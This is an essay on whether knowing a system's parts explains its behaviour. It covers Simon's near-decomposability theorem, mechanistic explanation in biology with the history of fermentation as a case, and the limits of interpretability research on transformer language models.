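# Near-decomposability and the gap between knowing a system's parts and explaining its behaviour

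## What it takes to explain a whole by its parts

Scientists often try to explain a complicated system by listing its components, finding out what each one does, and working out how they produce the system's behaviour together. Sometimes they learn what every component does and still cannot explain the behaviour of the whole. Herbert Simon, an American economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, argued that the method can work when a system is nearly decomposable, meaning that the parts within each subsystem interact strongly while the subsystems interact weakly, but not negligibly, with one another. Philosophers of science disagree about how much the parts explain even in such systems. Researchers have since tried the method on a microprocessor whose workings engineers already knew, on nervous systems whose wiring anatomists have mapped, and on neural networks trained to produce text.

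Two electronic components, an AND gate and an XOR ("exclusive or") gate, are enough to show the difficulty. Each takes in two signals, which can be 0 or 1, and puts out one. The AND gate puts out 1 when both inputs are 1, and the XOR gate puts out 1 when exactly one of them is. If both gates receive the signals A and B, they form a half adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits. The XOR gate gives the sum digit and the AND gate gives the carry, so 1 plus 1 comes out as binary 10, which is two. Suppose the same gates are connected in series instead, so that the AND gate receives A and B, and the XOR gate receives A and the AND gate's output. The result, (A AND B) XOR A, is 1 only when A is 1 and B is 0, so the pair now computes "A and not B" instead of adding.

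| A | B | Half adder: carry | Half adder: sum | Gates in series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The inventory is identical, one AND gate and one XOR gate, and each gate on its own does exactly the same thing in both devices. Only the connections differ. Knowledge of such a device therefore comes in four grades:

1. A list of parts.
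2. The role of each part.
3. The organisation of the parts, here the wiring.
4. A recomposed model, built from the first three, that predicts what the whole will do in new conditions.

The word "role" can mean what a gate does by itself, which a technician can find by testing it on a bench, or what the gate contributes to the device around it. For example, the AND gate supplies a carry in the half adder, while in the series circuit it identifies the one case in which A is 1 and the output must still be 0. Nobody can learn what the gate contributes from the gate alone, so a full answer at the second grade needs some of the third.

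The fourth grade seems to add little here, because two inputs allow only four cases and the table lists them all. A device with 64 inputs has about 18 billion billion cases. Its investigators have to trust a model on cases they never used to build it, and they gain reason to do so when the model predicts such cases correctly.

### Taking apart and putting back

A mechanism consists of parts and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, also require that the structure perform a function. The "minimal" definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) drops that requirement. Under both definitions, organisation distinguishes a mechanism from an aggregate, a whole whose property is simply the sum of its parts' properties. Povich and Craver (2017), in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and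 Emergence*, give the concentration of a fluid as an example of an aggregate property, because rearranging the particles doesn't change it. Their smallest example of a mechanism is a pair of stacked toothpicks, which can catapult a raisin although neither toothpick can do so alone.

Decomposition means dividing a system into parts, or its activity into simpler operations. Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out that different researchers, working in different fields, often do these two tasks, and that fitting the results together can take a long period of mutual revision. The parts useful for explaining a system are "working parts", which perform operations that help explain what the system does. Most ways of dividing a system don't produce such parts. An anatomist could cut a brain into cubes, for example, but no cube would perform an operation that helps to explain anything.

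Localization means assigning an operation to the part or parts that carry it out. Biologists localized the three main stages of cellular respiration, the process by which cells harvest energy from food, in the fluid of the cell, the interior of the mitochondrion, and the folds of the mitochondrion's inner membrane. Successfully localizing an operation in a part is also evidence that the part exists. Many biologists long suspected that the Golgi apparatus, which they could see in stained cells, was an artefact of the stain. George Palade was among the doubters until he showed that newly made proteins travel to it and collect there for secretion. Serious investigators stopped doubting that the structure existed once they knew what it did.

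Ablation, which neuroscientists call a lesion, means removing or neutralising a part to see what changes. It is a natural test of localization, but the two gates show how it can mislead. If the AND gate's output is fixed at 0, the half adder loses its carry and gives 0 for 1 plus 1, while the other three sums stay right. The series circuit copies A, which is also wrong only when both inputs are 1. An experimenter who never tried that case would conclude that the AND gate does nothing in either device. If the gate's output is fixed at 1 instead, the series circuit puts out the opposite of A, which is wrong in three of the four cases. The result of an ablation therefore depends on the cases tried and on what the experimenter puts in the part's place. Redundancy makes the problem worse, because, as Povich and Craver note, some mechanisms contain parts that can be manipulated without affecting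 the whole when other parts compensate.

In recomposition, the investigator puts the described parts back together, in a model or in the system itself, to see whether they produce the behaviour of the whole. A diagram cannot do this because it is static. Bechtel and Abrahamsen observe that readers have to imagine the motion themselves, and that people manage this for simple systems but lose track once many components act on one another at the same time. Scientists therefore use scale models, equations and computer simulations. If a simulation fails to reproduce the behaviour, its builders learn that they have missed a part, a role or a connection.

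### Predicting, changing, understanding

People who ask for an explanation of a system may want to predict what it will do next, to repair or alter it, or to understand why it does what it does.

Prediction can succeed without any knowledge of parts. The last column of the table is enough to predict the series circuit's behaviour perfectly, although it contains no information about the gates. Philosophers call such a description a phenomenal model. Under the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, it covers a mechanism's inputs, outputs and modulators but leaves out the relevant internal causes. Similarly, a barometer reading can be used to predict a storm, but the change in air pressure explains it.

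Reversing the order of the gates shows what the column leaves out. In the reversed circuit, the XOR gate receives A and B, and the AND gate receives the XOR gate's output and A. This circuit, (A XOR B) AND A, also computes "A and not B". Its table matches the original's in every row, so observing inputs and outputs can't distinguish the two circuits unless a gate is broken. If the AND gate is stuck at 0, the original series circuit outputs A, while the reversed one always outputs 0.

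A technician with a parts list and spares can repair a device by replacing each gate in turn until it works again, without learning what it computes. But the parts list alone would not let her predict any of the working device's outputs. To understand the device, she also needs to know how the gates are wired and how they act through that wiring, well enough to say what would have happened if a gate or connection had been different.

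### Inside a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The standard design for large models is the transformer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains how it works for readers outside the field.

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, a small calculation that adds up incoming numbers and outputs another number, its activation, usually after a filter has suppressed weak totals. Weights are numbers that set how strongly, and in which direction, one neuron affects another. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer works on the results of earlier ones.

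A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vector through a stack of blocks. A block contains two kinds of layer. The attention layer consists of several attention heads, each of which fetches information from earlier tokens: if "water" and "mud" came before, heads can shift the vector for "bank" away from finance and towards rivers. The feed-forward layer, where the neurons sit, then processes each token's vector separately. Both layers add their results to the vector they received. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the rule, with some details of normalisation left out, as

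h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the vector for token i after block l, and a and f are the contributions of the attention layer and the feed-forward layer. This running vector is the residual stream, from which every layer reads and to which every layer adds. After the last block the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the residual stream is the only channel through which components in different layers communicate. The two gates had a separate wire for each connection. In a transformer everything travels along the same one, and a later component can pick up what any earlier component left there.

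Researchers describe the contents of the stream and the layers as features. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for some property of the input. On the usual hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible vectors, and the further the vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is active. The word "feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, though they admitted this was slightly circular.

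Real networks seldom dedicate their neurons so neatly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses three colours in two dimensions to show how this kind of storage could work. Red, green and blue are represented by arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and the reading for each colour is how far the current vector extends along its arrow. When only red is present, the red reading is 1, and the green and blue readings are each minus one half. A filter that sets negative values to zero removes both false readings. When all three colours are present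 at full strength, the arrows cancel, every reading is zero, and the information is lost, so the scheme works only if the colours seldom occur together. If the two axes of the plane are neurons, each neuron responds to at least two colours, however one turns the arrows.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. They trained a network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and varied how often the features were active. When features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks, and the question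 remains open.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the network as a graph of nodes joined by weighted edges, and a circuit as a smaller graph inside it that suffices for a given task. The paper takes its idea of mechanism directly from Bechtel and Abrahamsen.

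### Full access without an explanation

Anyone who holds a model's files can read every weight, record every activation, alter any part and run the same input again, which is more access than any biologist has had to a living system. But engineers design the model's training process rather than its abilities, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) states that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. The paper cites a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The transformer used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers recognised the method only in retrospect.

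A language model fits the four grades oddly. The list of its parts is complete, and the weights specify every connection, so its organisation is known too. Even prediction seems possible, since a copy of the model will do what the original does. But running a copy doesn't count as recomposition, because nobody has described what the parts do, and the copy is as hard to understand as the original. It is not even clear which parts should be assigned roles. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads, like neurons, respond to unrelated things, and that single layers seem too coarse a unit. Dividing a network along the lines of its architecture may therefore be more arbitrary than it looks, closer to dicing a brain into cubes.

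Researchers can nevertheless change a model's behaviour through features they have found. In 2024 a team at the AI company Anthropic located a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet and held it at ten times its normal maximum. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when the model was asked about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. The intervention shows that the feature affects what the model writes, but not how the rest of the network turns that feature into a sentence. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to achieve other practical goals. Since either is enough, steering a model towards talking about a bridge could count as understanding, even if nobody could predict the model's next answer on another subject.

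Recomposition is a harder test, and Sharkey and colleagues describe an example from 2024. Gao and colleagues trained a second network to rewrite activity inside GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, as a small selection from a catalogue of 16 million candidate features. When they replaced the original activity with the rewritten version, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

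## Simon's case that weakly linked subsystems can be understood separately

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a complex system, roughly, as one with many parts that "interact in a nonsimple way". The whole is more than the sum of its parts only in the practical sense that its properties, though they follow from the parts and their laws, are hard to derive. A scientist could therefore be a reductionist in principle and a "pragmatic" holist in daily work.

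Simon's remedy was to look for subsystems. He used the word "hierarchy" for any system made of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, down to a lowest level that the investigator chooses not to divide further. No part has to be in charge of the others. The subsystems of a cell or a galaxy are usually visible as clusters in space, but those of a society are not, so he proposed to find them by recording who interacts with whom, and how often. He also remarked that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong interactions over great distances. Where interactions depend on such links, location is a poorer guide to which parts belong to the same subsystem.

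### Two rooms with two cubicles each

Near-decomposability concerns the strength of the interactions between subsystems, and Simon summed up its consequences in two propositions. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, its behaviour depends on the others only "in an aggregate way", that is, through some overall quantity rather than the details of what happens inside them.

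Simon illustrated this with a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at widely different temperatures, those within a room will have nearly the same temperature after several hours, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly one temperature.

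A building with two rooms, A and B, and two cubicles in each is small enough to work out. Heat flows between two cubicles at a rate equal to the difference in their temperatures multiplied by a coupling. Let the coupling be 1 between cubicles in the same room, and e between any two cubicles in different rooms. The temperature of the first cubicle in room A then changes at the rate

dA₁/dt = (A₂ − A₁) + e(B₁ − A₁) + e(B₂ − A₁)

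and the other three cubicles have equations of the same form. Subtracting the equation for A₂ from the one for A₁ makes everything about room B cancel:

d(A₁ − A₂)/dt = −(2 + 2e)(A₁ − A₂)

Averaging over each room instead gives, for the average temperatures A and B,

d(A − B)/dt = −4e(A − B)

Temperature differences inside a room therefore shrink at the rate 2 + 2e, and the difference between the rooms shrinks at the rate 4e. With e = 0.01, the rates are 2.02 and 0.04, so differences inside a room shrink about fifty times as fast as the difference between rooms. If the cubicles in room A start at 30 and 10 degrees and those in room B at 20 and 0, the temperatures change as follows.

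| Time | Cubicles in room A | Cubicles in room B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 and 10 | 20 and 0 |
| 1 | 21.13 and 18.48 | 11.52 and 8.87 |
| 3 | 19.46 and 19.41 | 10.59 and 10.54 |
| 25 | 16.84 and 16.84 | 13.16 and 13.16 |
| 100 | 15.09 and 15.09 | 14.91 and 14.91 |

At time 3, the rooms are near 19.4 and 10.6 degrees, but the two cubicles in each room differ by less than 0.05 degrees, so one thermometer per room is enough from then on.

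If we ignore the leak between the rooms by setting e to 0, we predict 21.35 and 18.65 degrees for room A at time 1, which is close. At time 100 we still predict 20 degrees, but the room has cooled to about 15. We can therefore ignore weak links in the short run but not in the long run, which is why Simon's definition says that they are not negligible.

In this building, room B only ever affects room A through its average temperature, because each cubicle exchanges heat equally with both cubicles in the other room. In most buildings, this is true only after the temperatures within each room have evened out. Suppose the only shared wall lies between the cubicle at 10 degrees in room A and the one at 20 degrees in room B. At first, heat flows from the cooler room into the warmer one, which no one could predict from the averages. A few time units later, each cubicle is close to its room's average,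 and the heat flow can be predicted from the averages.

The simplification disappears when the coupling is strong. With e = 0.5, differences inside a room shrink at the rate 3 and differences between rooms at the rate 2. By the time the cubicles in a room agree to within 0.05 of a degree, the rooms are less than 0.2 of a degree apart, so there is never a period when only the room temperatures matter. At e = 1 both rates are 4 and the wall is no different from a partition, so the rooms are no longer thermally distinct units.

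### The theorem of 1961

The example and the proof both come from an earlier paper, *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961), which Simon wrote with the economist Albert Ando. Ando and Simon represented a system by a matrix, a square table in which each entry gives the effect of one variable on another. If the variables of each subsystem are listed together, a nearly decomposable system has its large entries in square blocks along the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere. They showed that such a system behaves like a set of independent subsystems, one for each block, combined with an aggregate system that has one variable for each subsystem.

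Simon and Ando wanted their theorem to be of practical use. Economists often study one market while ignoring its weak links to the rest, and the theorem gives conditions under which this is justified. According to *Stochastic Data Clustering* (2010), Simon and Ando also wanted to use short-run observations alone to predict where an economy would settle in the long run.

Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020), in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, restate the theorem for a Markov chain, a system that jumps at random from state to state with fixed probabilities. Take a matrix of jump probabilities with no links at all between its blocks. For any error ε that an investigator is willing to tolerate, there are a number δ and a time T such that every matrix within δ of the unlinked one allows two approximations:

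- Before T, she can treat the blocks as separate systems, and her predictions for the individual states stay within ε of the truth.
- At all times, she can predict the total probability in each block, again to within ε, from a small matrix with one row and one column per block. After T she can also recover the details inside a block from its total, because the probabilities within a block keep nearly fixed proportions.

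In each of the two rooms, the corresponding fixed pattern is that both cubicles have the same temperature. *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) describes the same two phases by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by itself. After fairly few multiplications, the rows within each diagonal block become nearly identical, so the starting point within a block no longer matters. After many more, the starting block no longer matters either.

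Studying subsystems separately and summarising each by one number are different simplifications, and Shpak, Stadler and colleagues point out in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes* that they become available at different times. In the two-room example, suppose an observer accepts errors of one degree. Until about time 1.5, she can study each room separately but needs all four thermometers. From 1.5 to about 5.6, she can study the rooms separately with one thermometer in each. After 5.6, too much heat has leaked between the rooms for her to ignore, so she has to study them together, although one thermometer in each is still enough. After about 58, one thermometer is enough for the whole building.

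### How much an investigator can leave out

Near-decomposability reduces the number of facts an investigator has to collect. A building with 100 rooms of ten cubicles has 499,500 pairs of cubicles. If the rooms are nearly independent, she needs only the couplings of the 4,500 pairs that share a room and one number for each of the 4,950 pairs of rooms, which is less than 2 per cent of the full list. She can also divide the work, since whoever studies one room doesn't have to wait for results from the other 99.

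This simplification lets an investigator recompose the system in stages. She can put each room together from its cubicles, replace the room with its average temperature, and then put the building together from the averages. An average is an aggregate in the strict sense, because swapping the temperatures of two cubicles leaves it unchanged. In the long run, then, she only has to keep track of the organisation among rooms. Simon gave examples at other scales. Chemists studying how two large molecules interact can usually ignore how each atomic nucleus in one acts on each nucleus in the other, and someone studying two nations need not trace how each citizen of one deals with each citizen of the other.

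Simon generalised the point into an "empty world hypothesis" that most things are only weakly connected to most other things, so a tolerable description can omit most interactions. *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025) takes this as a reason for confidence that people can understand complex things, and as a way to look for the tiny fraction of interactions that matter.

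Other kinds of repetition also shorten a description. Hierarchic systems often contain only a few kinds of subsystem. For example, all proteins consist of the same twenty amino acids. Simon described an array of 64 letters in 35 symbols by naming its repeated blocks. A scientist could exhibit a system with no redundancy, but could not give a description simpler than the system itself.

The physicist Walter Elsasser had argued that living things don't allow this kind of simplification. In a passage Simon quotes, Elsasser held that the structural details of protein molecules would eventually influence a cell at every level, and that their effects would not simply average out. Simon answered that biologists could separate the details that control slow development from those that control fast metabolism, and so could still hope to untangle the causes. But his answer assumes that the cell is nearly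 decomposable, which Elsasser's claim, if true, would rule out.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to linear dynamics, in which doubling a cause doubles its effect. Heat flow in the two rooms is linear, but adding a switch makes the system nonlinear. Suppose room B has an air conditioner that starts when the room's average temperature reaches 11 degrees. With a perfect wall, the average would stay at 10 and the air conditioner would never run. With e = 0.01, the average reaches 11 at about time 5.6 and the air conditioner starts, so a coupling as weak as before now determines whether the room is cooled.

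Linear analysis can work for a nonlinear system that stays near a steady state. Yu and colleagues simulated an electrical grid made of three copies of a standard test network with a few extra links between them. The grid's equations are nonlinear, but a linear approximation was enough to identify the three copies. When the researchers replaced one copy with a single variable, the simulated grid behaved much as before. When they replaced an arbitrary group of nodes in the same way, its behaviour differed greatly from the original. So the method can tolerate some nonlinearity if the investigator has found the right groups.

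Shpak and colleagues asked whether evolving populations meet the theorem's conditions. They expected a population to gather quickly around a nearby fitness peak and move slowly between peaks, as heat spreads quickly within a room but slowly between rooms. For organisms with a single set of chromosomes, they could rewrite the equations of mutation and selection in linear form. In that form, a wide range of cases met the conditions when mutations were rare, though some did so trivially. When Shpak and colleagues allowed recombination, which shuffles genes between individuals, the conditions were hard to satisfy.

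The theorem also starts from a given list of variables, which the investigator has to sort so that each belongs to exactly one subsystem. In a building, she can sort them by room. If she didn't know where the walls were, she might group the first cubicle of room A with the first of room B, and the second with the second. She would then find weak links within her groups and strong ones between them, and might conclude that the building has no parts worth studying separately. The theorem doesn't help her decide whether temperature was the right thing to measure, either.

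In some systems, the parts don't each belong to exactly one group. Yu and colleagues analysed a network of word associations from volunteers, who gave the first word that came to mind when they saw another. "Nature" belonged to five overlapping groups, and some words belonged to none.

Finally, every subsystem must settle internally before the exchange between subsystems makes much difference. This separation of time scales fails if even one subsystem is slow. If the partition in room B insulates only as well as the wall does, the coupling inside B is also 0.01, and differences inside B shrink at the rate 0.04, exactly as slowly as the difference between the rooms. One thermometer is still enough for room A, but room B needs two. Yu and colleagues see little reason to expect such uniform timing in large and varied networks. They also note that the permitted strength of the weak links, δ,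 can depend on every entry in the diagonal blocks, so an investigator has to know the dynamics of the whole system before applying the theorem.

Their alternative is to test one group of states at a time. They imagine a walker who moves at random along the links of a network. The group's retention, ρ, is the probability that she has not left it by time t. Its mixing, μ, measures how little her position within the group still depends on where she started. Both run from 0 to 1, and the group's severability is their average:

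σ = (ρ + μ)/2

If severability is high at time t, the group has little effect on its surroundings before t, and a single variable can represent it afterwards, whatever the rest of the system is like. This relaxes two of the theorem's requirements, since groups may overlap and each can have its own time scale. But because the test is local, it cannot detect patterns that exist only across the whole system.

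### How common such systems are

This mathematics doesn't show that any actual system is nearly decomposable. Simon conceded that matrices of the right kind describe "vanishingly few" of all thinkable systems, and fewer still if the links must be weaker. But he maintained that nature contains plenty of them. He found a clear example in chemistry, where the covalent bonds within a molecule typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, hydrogen bonds have about 10, and the forces between molecules more generally are weaker still.

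Economies fit the theorem less well. The price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other commodities and on overall measures such as the average price level, as the theorem requires, but consumption has strong links to most other sectors. Simon thought that this called for only a slight change to the idea of decomposability, but a hub of this kind can greatly narrow the gap between the rates of change within and between subsystems. If a corridor is added to the two-room building, with coupling 1 to every cubicle, differences inside a room shrink at the rate 3.02 and differences between rooms at the rate 1.04. The ratio drops from about fifty to about three, even though the walls are unchanged. An investigator can recover the simplification by recording the corridor's temperature throughout and treating it as an outside influence on each room. However, she has to know that the corridor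 is there, and she has a great deal to record if everything in the system passes through the hub, as everything in a transformer passes through the residual stream.

Simon told a parable to explain why nature should favour hierarchies. It concerns two watchmakers, Hora, who prospers, and Tempus, who loses his shop. Each makes watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora assembles units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of the larger units, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on.

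Simon supposed that the chance of an interruption while either man adds a part is p = 0.01, and multiplied three ratios. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for every watch, and Tempus only one. An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about 5, which is a factor of 20. Tempus completes an attempt with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 times in a million, while Hora completes one with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about nine times in ten, which is a factor of about 20,000. Tempus should therefore take longer by a factor of

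(1/111) × 20 × 20,000 ≈ 4,000

This is about twice the correct figure under Simon's assumptions. The factor of 20 compares interrupted attempts, but Hora completes nine in ten of his attempts, and each of those uses all ten parts. To complete an assembly of n parts, a watchmaker adds an average of ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p parts, including those he loses. This is about 2.3 million for Tempus's watch and about 1,170 for Hora's 111 assemblies, a ratio of nearly 2,000. The advantage also depends heavily on p. With one interruption per thousand parts, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora. With no interruptions, Tempus is faster, because he handles 1,000 pieces to Hora's 1,110.

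Simon warned against taking the estimate seriously, though he believed his assumptions understated the advantage of hierarchy. He concluded that complex forms evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms. Among possible complex forms, "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve." Even if that is right, a system assembled from stable units need not have weak links between them once it is finished. Hora's units hold together on the bench, but in a running watch they may drive one another as forcefully as the parts within each unit do.

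Another objection, which Povich and Craver trace to Bechtel and Stufflebeam, is that organisms are unlike watches, since watches don't reproduce and evolution doesn't assemble finished components one after another. Povich and Craver reply that Simon's point was about stability. In a nearly decomposable organism, damage to one component leaves the others working, and repairs to it don't disturb them. They add that networks of densely connected modules with few links between them keep their paths short when random attacks remove pieces.

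The reply appeals to survival under disturbance instead of speed of assembly. This makes the argument stronger, because natural selection acts on whole organisms that already work. The evidence from networks helps the argument less. Short paths show that signals can still cross a damaged network, but modules that exchange signals easily could also influence one another strongly. Povich and Craver also accept that some mechanisms, such as regular networks of simple nodes, have no modules between the individual node and the whole mechanism.

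Forty years after the parable, Simon (2002) made an argument that does not depend on piecemeal assembly. In *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*, he proposed that nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness much faster than others under the usual conditions of mutation, crossover and natural selection. An example in the 1962 paper suggests why they might. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a burglar who can test only complete combinations must expect to try fifty billion billion of them. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 500 trials, because he can set each dial separately. Selection could likewise improve one organ at a time if changes to it hardly affected the rest. Callebaut (2007) connects near-decomposability with a similar prediction in biology, that hierarchical development produces units of the body that can change independently.

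These arguments give some reason to expect weak links between the components of anything that had to evolve by mutation and selection. They don't establish how weak the links are in a given organism, and in the two-room building, whether the rooms could be understood separately depended on whether e was 0.01 or 0.5. They also don't cover systems that arose in other ways.

Simon also questioned whether hierarchies are as common as they appear. Complex systems without a hierarchy, he wrote, "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", because analysing them would take more memory and computation than people have. If so, the world looks hierarchic partly because investigators notice, and manage to explain, the parts of it that are. Simon left open how much of the appearance comes from this, and judged only that the evolutionary explanation was "at least half the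 truth". Counting the systems that scientists have explained by their parts cannot settle the matter, because the count would leave out the systems they failed to explain.

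## The mechanists' case that parts explain a system once their organisation is known

A biologist who starts work on an unfamiliar system usually does not know whether it is nearly decomposable. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993, reissued 2010), the philosophers of science William Bechtel and Robert Richardson examined what biologists have done in that position, drawing on the history of biochemistry, genetics and neuroscience. They treat decomposition and localization as heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but can fail. Both rest on the assumption that nature is largely decomposable and arranged in hierarchies, which Bechtel and Richardson accept is sometimes false.

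Biologists still have a good reason to use the rules. Bechtel (1997) argues in *Dynamics and Decomposition* that even a wrong localization is useful if it is simple, because new evidence can often show both that it is wrong and how to revise it. Research on fermentation went through several such revisions.

### Fermentation, from one agent to a pathway

Bechtel and Richardson describe several "choice-points" in the search for a mechanism, where different choices lead scientists to different models of the same system. An early choice is deciding which system produces the phenomenon. The third chapter of *Discovering Complexity* calls this identifying the locus of control.

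Yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide. In the nineteenth century, the chemist Justus von Liebig held that decaying matter made the sugar break down, while Louis Pasteur held that living yeast cells did. Biologists who sided with Pasteur could then look inside the cell for a part that ferments sugar, or conclude that fermentation belongs to the living cell as a whole and that no study of its parts would explain it. The book's fifth chapter, "The Rejection of Mechanism", is about scientists who gave up on explanation by parts in this way.

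In 1897 the German chemist Eduard Buchner ground up yeast with sand, pressed out the juice, and found that the juice fermented sugar without any living cells. He attributed the fermentation to a single enzyme, or biological catalyst, which he named zymase. Bechtel and Richardson call this kind of claim direct localization, because it assigns a system's whole activity to one component. Buchner's work let chemists experiment on fermentation outside the cell, but zymase explained little about how fermentation happens. Saying that yeast ferments sugar because it contains something that ferments sugar only describes the phenomenon again on a smaller scale.

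In about 1906 the British chemists Arthur Harden and William Young found evidence that zymase was more than one substance. They forced yeast juice through a filter that held back large molecules. Neither the residue nor the filtered liquid could ferment sugar on its own, but a mixture of the two could. They also found that the juice fermented faster when they added phosphate, although neither sugar nor alcohol contains any.

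Biochemists moved on to complex localization, which divides an activity into simpler operations and assigns each to its own component. They looked for a chain of reactions leading from sugar to alcohol, with an enzyme for each. The intermediate compounds were hard to isolate because yeast converts them almost as soon as they form. *Mechanism of enzyme action* (1929) states that yeast must be able to act further on any such compound, so a biochemist could test a candidate by feeding it to yeast. Carl Neuberg's 1913 scheme included methylglyoxal as an intermediate, which yeast hardly ferments, and biochemists eventually dropped the scheme.

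A simple chain still did not explain why fermentation needed phosphate, or the small molecules that had passed through Harden and Young's filter. Biochemists worked this out mostly in the 1930s. Cells carry energy in a molecule called ATP, which forms when a related molecule, ADP, takes on a phosphate. They carry hydrogen on another small molecule, the coenzyme NAD⁺. Yeast first uses ATP to attach phosphates to the sugar, which then splits in half. Each half gives up hydrogen to NAD⁺ and picks up another phosphate from the surrounding liquid. The halves then transfer their phosphates to ADP, forming ATP. The rest of each half loses carbon dioxide, takes hydrogen back from the coenzyme and becomes alcohol. For one molecule of glucose, a simple sugar, the gains and losses are as follows.

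| Stage | ATP | Free phosphate | NAD⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attaching phosphates to the sugar | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Removing hydrogen from the two halves | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Handing phosphates to ADP | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Making alcohol | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Total | +2 | −2 | 0 |

The NAD⁺ column adds up to zero only because the last stage regenerates the NAD⁺ that the second stage uses. If the last stage is blocked, the second soon runs out of NAD⁺ and stops, unless something else takes the hydrogen, whereas in a simple chain the earlier reactions would keep running. German manufacturers used this during the First World War to make glycerol for explosives. They added sulphite, which binds the compound that would have become alcohol, so the yeast passed its hydrogen to a different compound and made glycerol instead.

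The ATP column shows why fermentation in the pressed juice uses up free phosphate. Each sugar that completes the pathway yields four ATP, enough to attach phosphates to two new sugars. In a living cell, other processes use the surplus ATP and release its phosphate. The juice has the same fermentation enzymes but hardly any of these other processes, so for every sugar that ferments, roughly one more is left with its phosphates attached. Fermentation slows down when the free phosphate runs out and speeds up again when a chemist adds more.

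Bechtel and Richardson call a system with this kind of feedback an integrated system. Bechtel says that its components have only "first-order independence". A biochemist can say which reaction each enzyme carries out, but how fast the enzyme works at a given moment depends on the others. Bechtel notes in *Organization and Biological Mechanisms* that biochemists still draw fermentation as a line from glucose to alcohol with the NAD⁺ reactions off to one side, although those reactions form cycles that link different steps of the main pathway. In *Building interlevel pathways* (Bechtel, 1986), he concludes that any explanation of fermentation must include the organisation discovered in the 1930s as well as the chemistry of the individual reactions.

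None of the enzymes in the finished account ferments sugar. Bechtel finds the same thing in James Watt's governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the flywheel speeds up, two arms on a spindle swing outwards, and their linkage partly closes the steam valve. The arms respond to centrifugal force and the valve restricts steam, but no single part regulates speed. To explain the regulation, an engineer has to add that the angle of the arms carries information about the speed in a form that can move the valve.

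Learning about a mechanism can also change what scientists think it does, which is the subject of the book's eighth chapter, "Reconstituting the Phenomena". Buchner wanted to know how yeast makes alcohol, but the bottom row of the table suggests that yeast is really making ATP and that the alcohol is waste.

### Wimsatt's conditions for an aggregate

The philosopher William Wimsatt set out four conditions that make a property of a whole a mere aggregate of its parts' properties, so that the parts' organisation makes no difference to it. Povich and Craver use these conditions to separate aggregates from mechanisms. The mass of a flask of yeast juice is an aggregate property, but the rate at which the juice ferments sugar depends on how its parts are organised.

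| Condition | Mass of the juice | Rate of fermentation |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping parts makes no difference | Replacing one enzyme with an equal mass of another leaves the mass the same | The same replacement stops fermentation |
| Adding or removing parts has a proportional effect | Removing 1 per cent of the material lowers the mass by 1 per cent | Removing the NAD⁺, which is far less than 1 per cent of the material, stops fermentation |
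| Taking the whole apart and reassembling it makes no difference | The masses of Harden and Young's two fractions add up to the original mass | Neither fraction ferments, though mixing them restores fermentation |
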